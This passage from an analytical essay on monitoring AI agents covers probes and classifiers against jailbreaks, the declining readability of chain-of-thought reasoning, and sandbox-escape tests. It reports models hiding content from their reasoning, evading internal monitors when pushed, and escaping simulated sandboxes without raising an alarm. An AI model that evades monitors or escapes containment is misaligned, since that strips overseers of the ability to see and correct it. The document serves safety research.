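| One classifier for input and output together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

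Computation falls about fortyfold compared with the single classifier, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a remaining overhead of roughly 1% of the cost of running the model. The security gain is less certain. In about 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours, attackers found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. At the previous generation's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be luck. No attacker found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

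The probe and the classifier also made different mistakes. Their scores on attacks agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers, which explains why combining them helped. This is the most encouraging result for monitoring agents, because it suggests that activations carry information that a second classifier reading the same text would miss.

Applying the method to agents would be harder. A probe detects whatever its labels describe, and "this deletion goes beyond what the user wanted" is much harder to label than weapons advice. If the agent sincerely believes abc123 is the right job, its activations may contain no sign of wrongdoing. A probe that detects guessing might help, but Anthropic's tests provide no evidence about that. Anthropic considers internal representations much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output, but its attackers were people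 typing requests. Control proposals are meant to guard against the model itself, whose training shapes its activations.

Normally, only the company running a model can read its activations, so an operator who rents the model and places a gateway in front of the tools has to rely on that company to run the probe and report the score.

### How long reasoning will stay informative

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full report on oversight, draws on interviews with 25 experts and calls written reasoning the most informative signal that monitors currently have. It treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum, useful where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. It describes methods that read activations as promising but not mature enough to compensate if reasoning becomes less useful. AISI thinks existing techniques largely work on today's models but depend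 on properties that nobody designed to last. The report identifies more than 20 ways those properties could erode.

A monitor learns from a model's reasoning only if the model needs to write its working down and doesn't tailor what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines a proxy for each condition: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and its controllability, or how far it can shape its reasoning on request. Models that predict text better after initial training (lower perplexity) can do more without writing, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and training on text from other models can increase controllability. Wang and colleagues describe both measures as imperfect, but conclude that models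 will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

The first of these trends is uncomfortable because developers can hardly avoid it. They can decide not to train a model on its reasoning, but better text prediction is a large part of what they are trying to achieve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same link and calls for every leading developer to publish its own figures.

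The evidence on how well models can control their reasoning has also become less reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at this, and that further training and longer thinking made them worse. Later that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra controlled its reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's tool use in its public products, which takes significant computation.

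AISI's own tests point the same way. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best previously tested model.

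*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar figure for a broader set of tasks, probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra solved so many of them. The same team had projected from data up to April 2026 that models would not reach about 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they would leave content out unprompted.

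Monitors that read only actions, the expected fallback if reasoning becomes uninformative, also did worse against a newer model. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes came to roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

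### Can training keep reasoning readable?

Developers could try to reward reasoning that looks good to a monitor, but the model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning. It accidentally graded the reasoning of several models and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability.

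Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way around the problem that involves no monitor. They add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information:

*I*(reasoning; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning),

where *H* measures uncertainty. The reward is high when someone who has read the reasoning can predict the output much better than someone who hasn't. The method improved monitorability in all three of the models that the researchers had chosen because their reasoning had become less readable, and it also helped with some models whose reasoning was intact.

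These results make the decline look less inevitable, but they come from test models rather than the most capable agents. The objective also doesn't quite match what a monitor needs. Reasoning that consists only of "I will delete abc123" predicts the call perfectly but doesn't explain why the agent chose that job.

### Indispensable or supplementary?

Reading an agent's reasoning or internal activity could help because its actions alone don't establish its intent. Tether can't distinguish a weakened password check from a harmless edit, for example, and the agent's reasoning may be the only sign of its purpose before the code is in use. The Stack reported after Astra's release that Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, said monitoring reasoning had "no good substitute now". After agents broke out of evaluations in the summer of 2026, companies moved quickly to lock down their systems, but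 Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that they cannot contain what they cannot see.

That argument shows that evidence from an agent's reasoning or internal activity would be valuable, but not that it will be available. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail precisely when the reasoning is the main clue.

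Those who put boundaries first draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A sandbox without network access stops an upload whether or not the agent has written down its reason, and it still does so if the model learns to reason silently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this view when it calls for a security argument that holds for any model. On this view, reasoning and probes can catch some of what the boundary permits, but nothing irreversible should depend on them. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists sandboxing and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring.

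The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking and rollback, will be enough to prevent harm. If it is, developers can rely on those safeguards even when they doubt the model. Otherwise, they need stronger evidence before deployment that the model is trustworthy.

For limiting the worst outcomes, the boundaries-first position is more convincing, because its guarantees hold even if the model is hostile, while those based on the model's reasoning or internal activity may not. It helps much less when an action falls inside the boundary. The agent is allowed to cancel jobs, and no network rule distinguishes abc123 from abc124. Reading the agent's reasoning could help here, since an agent that is merely mistaken has no motive to hide its guess. But it also has no particular need to write the guess down. Picking the closest name from a short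 list takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, or even six, and a capable model can do it without writing out any reasoning.
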